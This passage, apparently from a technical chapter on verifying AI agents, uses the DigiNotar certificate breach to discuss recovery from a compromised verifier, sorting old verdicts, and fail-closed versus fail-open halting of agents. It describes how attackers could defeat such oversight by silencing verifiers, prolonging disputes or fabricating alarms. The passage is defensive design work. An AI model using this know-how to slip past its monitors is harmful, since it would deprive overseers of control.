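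The investigators then had to decide which certificates people could still trust. They identified 531 false ones but couldn't show that the list was complete. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, which also held their own logs, and had tampered with the records. The investigators could still use suspicious entries as clues, but they couldn't rule out more false certificates just because a log looked clean.

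Proof that some signing keys were inactive during the break-in could have cleared part of the company's work. The keys were in a separate hardware module, and the intruder could use a key only while it was active. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and one card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. But DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the other cards. Some servers had also been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which showed that their keys were active.

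The investigators concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even those issued before the break-in, since a false certificate might look like an older genuine one. With an outside log of certificate hashes, people could have kept relying on many of the older certificates, because a false copy would have had a different public key and therefore a different hash.

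Withdrawing trust also hurt honest users. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, and most browser makers that still trusted it followed. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that Microsoft would delay its blocking update in the Netherlands for a week, at the government's request, to allow time to replace certificates. Dutch users could still install the update themselves. The trade magazine CIO reported that every business connected to the Dutch vehicle authority, including insurers and the police, had to switch certificates at the same time to keep their automated communication working.

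A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20. Its government certificates were revoked on September 28, and most of its remaining public certificates on November 1. The tax administration kept some certificates in use after adding other security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

### Recovering from a confirmed compromise

Recovery starts with isolating the compromised verifier and copying its disks. At DigiNotar, investigators made about 400 disk images of 265 systems. They couldn't copy two systems that the tax administration needed to keep running, and work on other live machines risked overwriting traces.

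The operator then rebuilds the verifier from a trusted image, which must either predate the break-in or be built from reviewed source code. Copying programs or settings from the old disk could bring the attacker back. The operator must also close the attacker's way in before reconnecting the machine.

The rebuilt verifier needs new keys, and relying parties must stop accepting the old ones. If the attacker also stole the processor's attestation key, the list of approved chips has to exclude that chip until its maker can give it a new identity.

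A relying party that never hears about a revocation will keep accepting the old key, so it should require recent proof that a key is still valid. An attacker could also use a false revocation order to remove an honest verifier. To limit this risk, one authorised party could suspend a key for a few hours, but permanent revocation could require several signatures.

The last task is to sort the old verdicts:

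| What survives | What to do with the verdict |
|---|---|
| A witnessed log shows that it existed before the earliest possible break-in | Let it stand |
| It may be later, but a sound copy of the evidence exists | Check the evidence again |
| Neither | Mark it "unverified" |

The cutoff is the earliest time the attacker could have gained control, not the day someone noticed the attack. At DigiNotar, those dates were at least 18 days apart. Correcting a verdict doesn't undo its effects. If a false "compliant" verdict let an agent copy patient records, the hospital still has to deal with the leak.

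### Failing closed and failing open

While an alarm is unresolved, the system has to either stop the agent or let it continue. A system that fails closed stops the agent unless the system receives a valid approval. A system that fails open lets the agent continue unless someone proves a violation.

Failing closed makes errors visible. With Prifti and colleagues' illustrative figures for a five-stage software project, about 45 percent of runs deliver an undetected defect if nothing enforces the checks. If each stage has three validators and a chance to repair what they find, at most about 3.3 percent do, and another 4.7 percent stop for a human decision. They point out that this benefit doesn't show up in automated benchmarks, which count a stopped task as a failure.

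Honest but inaccurate validators can still block a lot of good work. In the simulation with three validators that were right half the time, requiring all of them to approve let through 1.6 percent of bad tasks but rejected 87.6 percent of good ones. Requiring one approval let through 10.5 percent of bad tasks and rejected 52.5 percent of good ones.

At the base rates given earlier, the first check raises 1,000 false alarms for every real one, so halting the agent makes sense only if the harm it prevents is more than 1,000 times the harm done by an unnecessary halt. If a quick second check also raises the alarm, that threshold falls to ten times, which can be low enough to justify a halt.

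These figures assume that alarms come from ordinary faults and violations. If the system fails closed, stopping agents until they are cleared, an attacker can halt compliant agents by fabricating alarms, and a single validator with a veto can stop all work. If it fails open, letting agents continue until a violation is confirmed, an attacker can carry on by silencing the verifier or prolonging the dispute.

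A designer can limit both by making the response depend on the action. One alarm could block irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending them outside the hospital, while the agent continues reversible work. A full halt would require a second, independent verifier or evidence that anyone can check. If the second verifier doesn't answer by the deadline, the agent stays restricted, so an attacker can't free the agent by silencing that verifier. Accountable verdicts also make it risky for a verifier to fabricate alarms repeatedly, because each false accusation leaves signed proof against it.

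Stopping some agents is dangerous. For example, if an agent schedules a hospital's urgent operations, the hospital needs trained staff or a simpler program ready to take over. Without that backup, an attacker can delay treatment by triggering a false alarm.
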